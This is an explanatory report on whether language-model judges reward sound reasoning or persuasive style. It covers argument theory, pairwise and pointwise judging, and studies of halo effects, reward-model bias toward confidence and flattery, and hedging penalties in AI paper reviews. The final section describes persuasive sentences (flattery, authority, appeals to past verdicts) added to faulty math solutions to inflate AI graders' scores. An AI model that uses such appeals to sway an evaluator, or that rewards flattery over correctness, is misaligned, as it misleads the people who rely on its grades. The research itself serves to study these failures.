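# Persuasiveness versus logical soundness when language models judge arguments

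## What makes an argument sound, and what makes it persuasive

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now judge text as well as write it. Developers use them to compare other models' answers, and graders use them to mark work against a rubric. Much of the text they judge is argument, so they have to decide how good a case someone has made for a belief. That decision should depend on how well the reasons support the conclusion, but a model could respond instead to the wording, such as how confident or vivid it is. Researchers try to find out whether models' verdicts follow the reasoning or the wording, and they borrow most of their vocabulary from logic and rhetoric.

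### Premises, conclusions and support

An argument consists of statements called premises and the conclusion they are meant to support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), premises may guarantee that a conclusion is true or only make it more probable.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. An invalid argument is harder to spot when its premises and conclusion are all true. "All popes live at the Vatican; John Paul II lives at the Vatican; so John Paul II is a pope" had true premises and a true conclusion while he was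 alive, but the same reasoning would also show that a gardener living at the Vatican is a pope.

In the strict sense, a sound argument is a valid one with true premises. Very few everyday arguments meet that standard. "The forecast is for heavy rain, so take an umbrella" is invalid, since forecasts can be wrong, but it is still a good reason to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a looser test that many textbooks take from the philosophers Johnson and Blair. The premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to warrant accepting it. In this report, "sound" without a qualifier has the broad sense that the premises are acceptable and give the conclusion real support, whether deductive or probabilistic.

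Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid, but new information can remove the probabilistic support that makes an argument sound in the broad sense, as it does if the forecast turns out to be for another city. Anyone assessing a probabilistic argument therefore has to consider what it leaves out.

A fallacy is an argument whose premises support its conclusion less than they appear to, so a bad argument that looks bad to everybody is not a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* includes the example of someone who credits a fall in unemployment late in the year to the removal of a gasoline tax some months earlier, when new machinery or higher demand from abroad might have caused it. This fallacy is called *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". The encyclopedia also cites Battersby and Bailin, who describe fallacies as patterns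 of argument that are more persuasive than their value as evidence merits.

### Persuasion

Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves an audience towards its conclusion, for good or bad reasons. Unlike validity, it depends on the audience, and the only way to measure it is to try the argument on someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which good arguments often sway people, but also research suggesting that they do little to change beliefs tied to a person's identity.

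An argument can be sound or persuasive without being both. "This coin is fair and its tosses are independent, so after nine heads in a row the chance of tails is still one half" is sound, but many gamblers will not believe it. "He did not embezzle those paintings; think how his family suffered in the Depression", adapted from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, might well persuade a jury, even though it gives no reason to think the man innocent.

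In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle identified three sources of persuasion, and his terms are still in use. Ethos is the speaker's credibility, pathos is the audience's emotional state, and logos is the argument itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, he held that speakers must earn credibility through the speech itself, by showing practical intelligence, virtue and good will, and that prior reputation is not part of the art. Ethos is therefore relevant even when a judge sees only an anonymous text, because an expert tone can add credibility as a known name would. Pathos matters because emotion changes judgment. An angry person sees a grave offence where a person in a friendly mood sees a small one or none.

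For Aristotle, logos covers arguments that demonstrate their conclusion and also those that only seem to, so a fallacy persuades by logos too. He also treated ethos and pathos as more than decoration. He was fairly optimistic about the overall result because he thought people are naturally disposed towards the truth. He treated style, the various ways of saying the same thing, as a further topic. This is close to the idea of a rhetorical cue in work on model judges. A rhetorical cue is a feature of wording or presentation, such as confidence, length or emotional tone, that can vary while the premises and inference stay the same.

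### How a language model judges

A model judge is a language model with the task of scoring, comparing or choosing between texts. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as a formula:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the text to judge, $C$ is the context, usually a set of instructions and criteria, and $\oplus$ means joining the two into a single prompt. $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model's probability distribution over possible continuations of that prompt, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation, which may be a number, a choice, a label or a sentence. Taken literally, the formula explains why style is a worry. The verdict is a continuation of a prompt that contains both the argument's reasoning and its wording, and nothing in the procedure separates them apart from whatever the instructions ask for.

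In pointwise judging, the model scores one text alone. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, rate arguments from an online debate forum this way. One type of prompt, based on guidelines for expert annotators, contained an issue ("Is TV better than books?"), the writer's stance, the argument, and the definition of one of fifteen qualities. A second type, based on guidelines for novices, replaced the issue and stance with a conclusion ("TV is not better than books") and used a simpler definition. The model then rated the quality as high, medium or low, or answered "cannot judge". They repeated every prompt at least three times because a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

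In pairwise judging the model sees two texts and picks the better one. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, gave twelve freely downloadable models pairs of arguments on the same topic. The only permitted replies were "A", "B" and "Tie". To turn thousands of such choices into a ranking they used the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each argument $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

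$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times in four. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best account for the observed choices. Agreement with human choices was moderate. The best model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Whoever designs the prompt decides whether the judge can declare a tie. Gu and colleagues list prompts that force a choice between two texts, prompts that add a tie, and prompts that distinguish "both good" from "both bad". Without a tie option, a judge must pick a winner even when the two texts are equal in quality, so its choice must depend on something else.

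Both methods are in wide use. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, says model judges are used to rank the outputs of other models, fill public leaderboards, and train reward models, whose scores then guide the training of other models. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preferences for training, while pointwise scores matter more for reward models, grading by rubric and feedback to students. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds a listwise form, in which the model judges several candidates together. Gu and colleagues also mention academic peer review, where submissions have grown faster than the supply of reviewers.

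### One argument in four versions

Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on ten streets and injuries there fall by 30%. Someone concludes that the lower limit caused the fall. The table gives a sound and a fallacious argument for that conclusion, each in plain and in eloquent wording.

| | Plain | Eloquent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The town lowered the speed limit on ten streets. In the year after the change, the number of injuries on those streets was 30% lower than in the year before. On ten similar streets where the limit did not change, the number of injuries stayed flat. The lower limit therefore caused the fall. | The town had the courage to lower the speed limit on ten streets, and within a year injuries there had plunged by 30%. On ten similar streets where the limit never changed, the grim toll of injuries stayed stubbornly flat. The verdict is now beyond all doubt: the lower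 limit caused the fall. |
| **Fallacious** | The town lowered the speed limit on ten streets. In the year after the change, the number of injuries on those streets was 30% lower than in the year before. In the same period, the number of ambulance call-outs to those ten streets fell by 28%. The lower limit therefore caused the fall. | The town had the courage to lower the speed limit on ten streets, and within a year injuries there had plunged by 30%. Over that same year, the grim run of ambulance call-outs to those ten streets tumbled by 28%. The verdict is now beyond all doubt: the lower limit caused the fall. |

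The sound argument and the fallacious one differ only in their last premise, the sentence just before the conclusion. In the sound argument, that premise is that injuries did not fall on the comparison streets. This counts against any explanation that would affect both sets of streets, such as expensive fuel making people all over town drive less that year. The fallacious argument instead cites a fall in ambulance call-outs. Expensive fuel would have reduced call-outs as well as injuries, and the call-out figure is largely another count of the same injuries. The fallacious argument therefore still rests only on the order of events, though the ambulance figure makes it look better supported.

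The sound version is not valid, because something other than the new limit could explain the drop in injuries. The police may have begun to patrol only the ten streets with the new limit, or the town may have chosen those streets after an unusually bad year, in which case injuries would probably have fallen anyway. How much the comparison proves depends on how many such differences the word "similar" rules out. The fallacious version may have a true conclusion, but its premises do not show that it is true.

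All four texts are 53 words long and reach the same conclusion, so neither length nor a judge's approval of low speed limits can explain a preference among them. The eloquent versions add praise, emotional language and certainty to the same figures. This changes the claim as well as the style, because "beyond all doubt" asserts more than "therefore" does. Still, combining each of two levels of support with each of two styles lets an experimenter estimate the effects of support and style separately.

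### Tie-breaks and overrides

If a judge is asked which of the two sound texts is the better argument and picks the eloquent one, the judge has used wording to break a tie, because both texts give the same evidence and are equally sound. The two fallacious texts would work equally well for this test.

An override occurs when a rhetorical cue makes the judge prefer the worse argument. In pairwise judging, the judge shows an override if it picks the sound argument when both texts are plain but switches to the fallacious one when only that text is made eloquent. Both comparisons are needed, because a judge that cannot tell a comparison group from a repeated before-and-after figure might choose the fallacious text in any wording. In pointwise judging, the judge shows an override if it scores the eloquent fallacy above the plain sound text but the plain fallacy below it.

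*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of both kinds, using answers to formatting instructions instead of arguments. In the tie-break case, every answer followed all its instructions, but some were more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The four judges, open models from the Llama and Qwen families, could declare a tie, but did so in only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairwise comparisons. When they scored the answers separately, they gave identical marks in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases. In the override case, one answer followed the instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them. Judges usually ranked these correctly until the researchers made the defective answer assertive. Pairwise accuracy then dropped sharply, most of all when the answer broke only one or two instructions, while accuracy based on separate scores held steady.

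The headline figures from Tripathi and colleagues are harder to classify. In another experiment, on open-ended questions, they restyled whichever answer the judge had liked less. The verdict flipped in about 35% of pairwise cases and 9% of scored ones. But they compared the new verdict only with the judge's earlier preference and had no independent measure of which answer was better. In some of those flips, the new style may have overridden a difference in quality, while in others it may have broken a tie between answers of about equal merit.

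Random variation and the order of the answers can also break a tie, as well as style. Yagubyan gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of high-quality answers and repeated each comparison fifty times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but the judges still named winners. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. One of the models also favoured whichever answer came first. A single win for the eloquent speed-limit text, in one order, is therefore very weak evidence that eloquence swayed the judge.

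The dispute about model judges concerns how often tie-breaks and overrides happen, why they happen, and whether they are mistakes. Whether a tie-break is a mistake depends on the task. A judge choosing which text a newspaper should print can sensibly prefer the more eloquent of two equally sound arguments, but a judge asked which argument gives its conclusion more support should declare a tie. An override is harder to excuse, although one could argue that a confident writer is, on average, somewhat more likely to know the subject.

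## The view that argument quality is several qualities, not one

"Which argument is stronger?" can mean two things. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, quote a question that Perelman and colleagues raised in 1969 about whether a strong argument is one that "gains the adherence of the audience" or one that "ought to gain it". One view is that this ambiguity explains much of model judges' apparent bias toward style.

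People argue to persuade an audience, settle a dispute, complete an inquiry or recommend an action, and a text can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. Someone who asks for the stronger argument without naming a purpose has not specified which quality to judge. If a model judged persuasiveness, even the eloquent speed-limit fallacy could be the right choice, since it might win over more of the town. People who hold this view accept that the same choice would be wrong if the question were about evidence, but they object that an experimenter who never said which question was meant has not shown that the model made a mistake.

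### Three qualities and their parts

Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed theories of argument and grouped the qualities they found under three headings, each with several parts. Cogency is logical quality. Effectiveness is rhetorical quality, or success in persuading the target audience. Reasonableness is dialectical quality, or how far the argument helps people who disagree to resolve the issue.

| Quality | Part | What it requires |
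|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | Local acceptability | Each premise is rationally worthy of belief |
| | Local relevance | Each premise counts for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | The premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| **Effectiveness** | Credibility | The presentation makes the author worthy of belief |
| | Emotional appeal | The emotions it creates make the audience more open to the arguments |
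| | Clarity | The language is correct, mostly unambiguous and no more complex than it needs to be |
| | Appropriateness | The language supports credibility and emotion, and is in proportion to the issue |
| | Arrangement | The issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in the right order |
| **Reasonableness** | Global acceptability | The audience accepts the arguments as worth considering, and accepts the way the author states them |
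| | Global relevance | The text helps people reach a final conclusion on the issue |
| | Global sufficiency | The text rebuts the counter-arguments one could expect |

Cogency is roughly soundness in the broad sense, and none of its three parts concerns wording. Style is part of effectiveness by definition. Clarity and appropriateness are about language, arrangement is about order, and credibility and emotional appeal depend partly on how the author puts things. A judge rating effectiveness should therefore consider tone. Style also affects reasonableness, because global acceptability covers how an author states the arguments.

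The three qualities overlap even in theory. Good reasons help persuade people, so cogency contributes to effectiveness. A fallacious argument does little to resolve a dispute. Clarity also helps logic, since nobody can check a premise that is too vague to understand. Even a perfect judge's ratings of the three would therefore tend to correlate.

Researchers disagree about which qualities of an argument are logical. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) point out in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory* that whether a premise is acceptable depends on the audience. "Whales are mammals" is true, but some audiences would not accept it without further argument. They recommend moving acceptability out of logic, which would then cover only relevance and sufficiency. They also argue that nobody can rate the dialectical quality of an isolated argument, because its value in a dispute depends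 on who the other side is. They suspect that annotators who have only the text imagine an audience of their own.

Human ratings of argument quality reflect a mixture of qualities. For Wachsmuth and colleagues, three experts rated 304 argumentative texts from debate websites, scoring overall quality, each main quality and its parts from 1 to 3. Overall quality correlated at 0.84 with cogency, 0.81 with effectiveness and 0.86 with reasonableness. The question raters are asked can change which quality matters most. Gretz and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two arguments they would recommend to a friend for use in a speech. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that, in a check on 100 of the arguments, the answers correlated most with effectiveness. A model that matches human answers to such a question will therefore reward style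 too.

### How well models match human ratings

Some tests require only a single verdict. Rescala and colleagues (2024) gave a model the exchanges between two debaters and asked it to predict the winner. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (*Debatable Intelligence*, 2025) consider this a coarse measure because a win can come from any mixture of qualities. Their benchmark uses longer texts: 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each, 152 by expert human debaters and the rest by older automatic systems. Fifteen people rated each speech on a finer scale, from 1 to 5, according to how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues then put the same question to 23 models.

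Some of the models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B agreed with them more closely than that. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, but OpenAI's much more capable o3 also underperformed. The stronger judges also exaggerated differences between speeches. Qwen-72B and the human raters both gave human debaters an average of about 4, but Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than the human raters did.

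The five best judges, one from each model family, all scored new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so we don't know whether people would have agreed. GPT-4.1 wrote in tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. Good organization is a merit in an opening speech, so the judges may have been right. But the benchmark combines relevance, style, factual accuracy and strength of argument into one score, so the higher scores are not evidence that GPT-4.1 gave better reasons.

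Other researchers have asked models about each quality separately. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 pointwise prompts that each named one quality, using the same texts and expert ratings as Wachsmuth and colleagues. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Agreement among the experts was only 0.40, so Mirzakhmedova and colleagues limited their comparison of models with people to texts where all three experts, or all three novices, had given the same score.

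PaLM 2 reached 0.71 on appropriateness and on global relevance, but GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on local and global sufficiency. Local sufficiency is the part of cogency that concerns whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion, so this early model failed on the question that separates a sound argument from a fallacy. Both models are now obsolete, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

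Ocampo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that measured each quality separately. Their data set has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 pairs of these arguments. For each pair, a crowd worker had chosen the better argument on one of the three main qualities, and the twelve models answered the same questions. The researchers turned both sets of choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, counting a tie as one win for each side.

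Llama-70B with three solved examples in its prompt did best. The table compares its choices with two baselines, one that always answers "A" and one that answers at random. The last column gives the correlation between the strengths derived from the model's choices and from human choices.

| Quality | Llama-70B matches human choice | Always "A" | Random | Correlation of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
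| Logical | 53.0% | 48.3% | 35.6% | 0.474 |
| Rhetorical | 52.8% | 45.6% | 35.7% | 0.476 |
| Dialectical | 53.0% | 46.8% | 36.1% | 0.469 |

The headline kappa of 0.493 is much less impressive when compared with the baselines. Random guessing should have a kappa of about 0, but it scored 0.29 in this study, and always answering "A" scored between 0.41 and 0.44. The rankings are better evidence that the models have some skill, because always answering "A" produced a correlation of only about 0.1. It is hard to know how much higher a model could score, because only one crowd worker judged each pair on each quality, so there is no measure of how well people agree. Having the models think through the parts of each quality before answering did not consistently help.

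Llama-70B did equally well on all three qualities, but other judges have had more trouble with evidence than with presentation. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), model judges scored debate replies on four criteria. They failed most clearly on the criterion that covers factual accuracy and support from evidence, where their consensus differed most from the official results. Several judges can agree that a reply is convincing even if none of them has checked that the evidence supports it.

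### Whether the ratings separate

This view requires both an ambiguous question and a model that can distinguish logic from rhetoric. If the model is merely guessing which one the user wants, its ratings of the two should differ when someone asks about each by name. If one general impression influences every rating, the model has a different problem, called a halo effect, which psychologists have studied in human raters for about a century.

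The equal scores in Ocampo and colleagues' study could arise whether or not a model distinguishes the qualities. Ivanova and Gubelmann analysed the same data set and found that the human labels for logic, rhetoric and dialectic were identical for 23.7% of pairs. Their figures imply that exactly two of the three labels matched for another 62%. A judge who gave all three qualities whichever label was most common for that pair would match about 70% of the human labels. Llama-70B matched 53%, so it could have reached that score without distinguishing the qualities.

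Human ratings are an awkward standard of comparison because how clearly they separate the qualities depends on how they are collected. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.81 for cogency and effectiveness, 0.78 for cogency and reasonableness, and 0.75 for effectiveness and reasonableness. In another data set, two people each rated arguments on all three qualities. Excluding cases they could not judge, one gave all three the same score 55% of the time and the other 75%. The crowd labels look far more independent. In cases with a winner on both logic and rhetoric, the winner was the same only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But different workers may have labeled logic and rhetoric, so the low figure could come from disagreement between people rather than an ability to tell the two apart.

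The experts' scores for local sufficiency correlated at 0.73 with effectiveness, but at only 0.37 with clarity, 0.25 with emotional appeal and 0.23 with appropriateness. The experts seem to have thought that well-supported arguments persuade, as the theory predicts, and did not simply give well-worded texts high marks for logic. The correlations with style are low partly because most texts got the middle score for clarity and for emotional appeal, which leaves little variation to correlate.

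A high correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria doesn't prove a halo effect, because good writers may both reason and write well. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore fitted a statistical model of essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty, removed these effects from the scores, and measured halo as the correlation between what remained of a judge's scores on different criteria. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored 977 Portuguese school essays on five criteria. Their halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

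Trained human raters may be no better than models. Sunkavalli compared the two on the same criteria, using two sets of English essays. On the first set, the median model had a halo of 0.19, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median model had 0.37 and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli added this comparison after an earlier one, which used different essays for models and people, suggested the opposite. Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

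The format of the request also affects the halo. When six cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call instead of all five at once, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts separate judgments as its main method for the same reason. This result favors the view that argument quality is several qualities, since part of the apparent overlap between them comes from the request format. But about half the halo remained, and essay criteria are only a rough stand-in for logic and rhetoric. A direct test would have models rate the logic and the rhetoric of the same arguments in separate calls, then apply Sunkavalli's correction to both sets of ratings.

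Even a judge with clearly separate ratings might not use them to reach its overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a check for this. For each text $i$, it predicts the judge's overall verdict $o_i$ from the judge's own scores $f_{i1}, \ldots, f_{ik}$ on the $k$ criteria:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

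The $\beta$ values are the weights that best fit the verdicts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict the criteria don't explain. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, and the check uses whichever version fits better. The criteria explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. Some of the unexplained variation may be random noise, but with a judge like DeepSeek-R1-32B, a user still learns very little from the separate scores about why one text won.

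### Asking about logic alone

Some evidence suggests that distinguishing the qualities matters in practice. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), models held the top nine places when people ranked debaters by persuasiveness, but not when an automated procedure assessed the logic. Critics of the view can accept this and still object that an experimenter can easily remove the ambiguity by telling the judge to rate only the logic. If style still affects the verdict, the reason can't be that the judge is answering a different legitimate question.

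Defenders can partly reply that "logic" also depends on style. Wachsmuth and colleagues define it to include whether the premises are believable, and a judge who can't check a premise may reasonably consider how credible the author seems. The experts' ratings fit this idea. Their scores for local acceptability correlated at 0.54 with both credibility and appropriateness, compared with 0.39 and 0.23 for local sufficiency. Wording can also change the claim itself, as "beyond all doubt" does in the speed-limit example. A judge of logic should notice when a conclusion is stronger than the premises support, although that would count against the eloquent text.

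A narrower instruction answers most of this reply. The experimenter can follow Ivanova and Gubelmann and leave acceptability out, telling the judge to assume that the premises are true and rate only how well they support the conclusion. In the speed-limit example, the author's credibility should then not affect the rating, because the judge is told to take the injury figures as given. Only the difference in the last premise should affect it. If eloquence still produces an override under that instruction, the ambiguity of "stronger" cannot explain it. Nor could that ambiguity explain a judge that was told to rate only rhetoric but gave higher marks to conclusions it already accepted.

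## The view that model judges reward rhetoric regardless of soundness

On this view, model judges mostly reward an authoritative tone, because recognizing one takes far less work than checking the argument. Sound arguments tend to come in fluent, confident prose, so a judge can do fairly well by rewarding fluency and confidence without checking the support. More precise instructions would not help much, because a judge told to rate only the logic would still infer its quality from the wording.

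A simple equation makes the view more exact. Suppose a judge's score for a text is

$$\text{score} = \alpha S + \beta R + \varepsilon$$

where $S$ is the text's soundness, $R$ is the strength of its rhetorical cues, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights the judge gives to soundness and to rhetoric. Taken literally, "regardless of soundness" means that $\alpha$ is zero, which is too strong to be plausible. The more serious version is that $\beta$ is large compared with $\alpha$, so a modest advantage in wording often outweighs a real advantage in soundness. An experimenter who changes only the wording learns about $\beta$ but not about $\alpha$. That is enough to demonstrate tie-breaks, which happen whenever $\beta$ is above zero. How often overrides happen depends on both weights.

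### How a judge could learn the habit

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text. Good reasoning and polished prose probably occur together in that text, because textbooks and journals are better reasoned and better edited than most online writing.

More direct evidence concerns a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ and predicts the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, taking $e^{r}$ as the answer's strength. Training adjusts the scores to improve these predictions, so the scores can depend on any feature that helps predict the choices. If people usually choose answers that are both correct and neatly laid out, a reward model can predict many of their choices from the layout alone. A chatbot that learns to earn high scores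 then acquires the same preferences, and developers use chatbots as judges.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this argument to confidence, arguing that human raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training teaches models to answer confidently. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects similar evidence for other features. The answers people choose tend to be longer, and agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer they prefer.

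A reward model can also exaggerate the preferences in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer in a pair used a list format, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite other answers to increase their length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, and asked people and models to choose between the versions. On average, having more of one of these features correlated at −0.12 with being chosen by people but at +0.36 with being chosen by the reward model. Ordinary chatbots acting as judges showed a similar gap, choosing the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. People rated only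 100 pairs per feature, and the correlations don't prove that the training data caused the models' preferences, but the results are what one would expect if it did.

The clearest cases of phrasing overriding correctness come from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models on correct and incorrect answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Adding a short expression of doubt to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, because some correct answers that had beaten a wrong answer lost to it once they were hedged. All five models also preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer, although the hedged one is more honest. These were mostly short answers to factual questions, so the results show how phrasing affects judgments of correctness, not judgments of how well premises support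 a conclusion.

Fein and colleagues' results for length show that training can also produce the opposite bias. An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalized them, and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, and apparently overcorrected. The training explanation therefore implies that judges will use whatever surface features were associated with better-rated answers in their training data, not that they will always reward rhetoric. It also implies that these features can change from one generation of models to the next.

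### Research papers that sound more or less certain

Prompted judges are also biased against hedging, including in long and technical arguments. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, which had accepted half of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote four new versions of each paper: one that sounded more confident, one less confident, one more like a native English speaker, and one more like a non-native speaker. It was instructed to keep every claim, number and citation and to make no grammatical errors. Six models then reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

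| Reviewer | Original | High confidence | Low confidence | High minus low | Papers where high / low scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 0.14 | 20% / 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 0.41 | 40% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 0.22 | 36% / 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.51 | 52% / 9% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.31 | 36% / 10% |
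| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 0.78 | 55% / 19% |

Every reviewer gave the high-confidence versions higher scores on average. The differences are small for a single paper. When GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the same paper repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, compared with 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But small shifts matter near a cut-off. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept 21.0% of the papers only in the high-confidence version and 2.8% only in the low-confidence version. Its scores for the original papers were also the closest to those of human reviewers, so a model can agree with people and still have this bias.

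Polished English had almost no effect on the reviewers' scores. Average scores for the native and non-native versions differed by 0.1 at most, and none of the six differences was statistically significant. The reviewers could notice the difference in style. When the researchers told them to give weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 favoured the native version almost seven times as often as the non-native one. If judges rewarded rhetoric in general, we would expect the more varied, sophisticated English to score higher even without that instruction.

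The effect of confidence may also be mainly a penalty for heavy hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", per 1,000 words. The high-confidence versions had 0.8 and the low-confidence versions had 13.6, about nine times as many as the originals. Boosters such as "clearly" changed much less, from 1.9 in the originals to 3.2 in the high-confidence versions and 0.7 in the low-confidence ones. The high-confidence versions are therefore much closer to how researchers normally write. The scores are consistent with a hedging penalty. All six reviewers scored the low-confidence versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the high-confidence versions significantly above them, and Claude and Gemini scored them significantly below. Comparisons with the originals are somewhat unfair, because Claude Opus 5 also had to remove references to appendices,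 which could make the rewritten papers look less complete.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues separated hedges from boosters by editing the rewritten papers automatically and giving them to three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the high-confidence version lowered scores from all three. Removing its extra boosters made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the low-confidence version lowered scores, which is the opposite of what a taste for confident language would produce. The edits followed word lists and simple rules, so a text with many hedges and many boosters may just have read badly. Even so, the evidence for a hedging penalty is much stronger than the evidence for a reward for bold claims. (EMBER, a benchmark for hedging in short answers, comes up under the next view.)

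Hedging can also change an argument, despite the instruction to keep every claim. In one of the researchers' sample passages, "evaluate" became "attempt to assess", and a referee may reasonably trust an attempt less than a completed evaluation. But hedging a conclusion should, if anything, make an argument sounder, because "the lower limit may have caused the fall" needs less evidence than "the lower limit caused the fall". The low-confidence versions hedged both premises and conclusions, so the hedging could have raised or lowered a perfect judge's scores.

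The separate scores for soundness and evidence make the result harder to dismiss as a legitimate response to style. All six reviewers rated the high-confidence versions higher than the low-confidence ones on soundness, evidence and significance, while the native versions gained only on clarity, and only with four reviewers. Hedging evidently affected the soundness scores, though not every kind of style did. However, each reviewer gave all its scores in a single response, which is when the halo effect described in the previous section is strongest. A worse overall impression could have lowered the soundness score even if the reviewer's assessment of the reasoning was the same.

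The study compares versions of the same paper, so it measures $\beta$. It would be an override if Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the hedged version of a good paper but accepted a slightly worse paper. This would probably happen, given how many decisions changed, but Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not pair stronger papers with weaker ones to count how often.

### Faulty mathematics with an appeal to the grader

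Mathematics solutions are a convenient test case because there is little dispute about whether they are right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions that contained errors in calculation, logic or notation. They used up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks, which ranged from school arithmetic to competition questions. They then added persuasive sentences based on seven techniques, which they classified under Aristotle's logos, pathos and ethos. Fourteen model judges scored the solutions for correctness from 0 to 5, with and without the additions.

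The largest reported increase from a single technique was 8%, when adding text that appealed to the judge's past verdicts raised the average score GPT-3.5 Turbo gave faulty solutions to competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques raised another judge's scores by up to 10.6%.

Average effects were smaller, and the published averages are too high because they count only the cases where the score rose. The table covers four judges on six benchmarks, or 24 cases for each technique. The last column is calculated from the researchers' full results for those cases, including the ones where the score fell.

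| Technique | What the addition does | Cases where the score rose | Average change in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Appeals to the judge's past verdicts | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for fair credit in return for effort | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Links approval to the judge's role and values | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Reports an expert's approval | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
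| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Reports that most people agree | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

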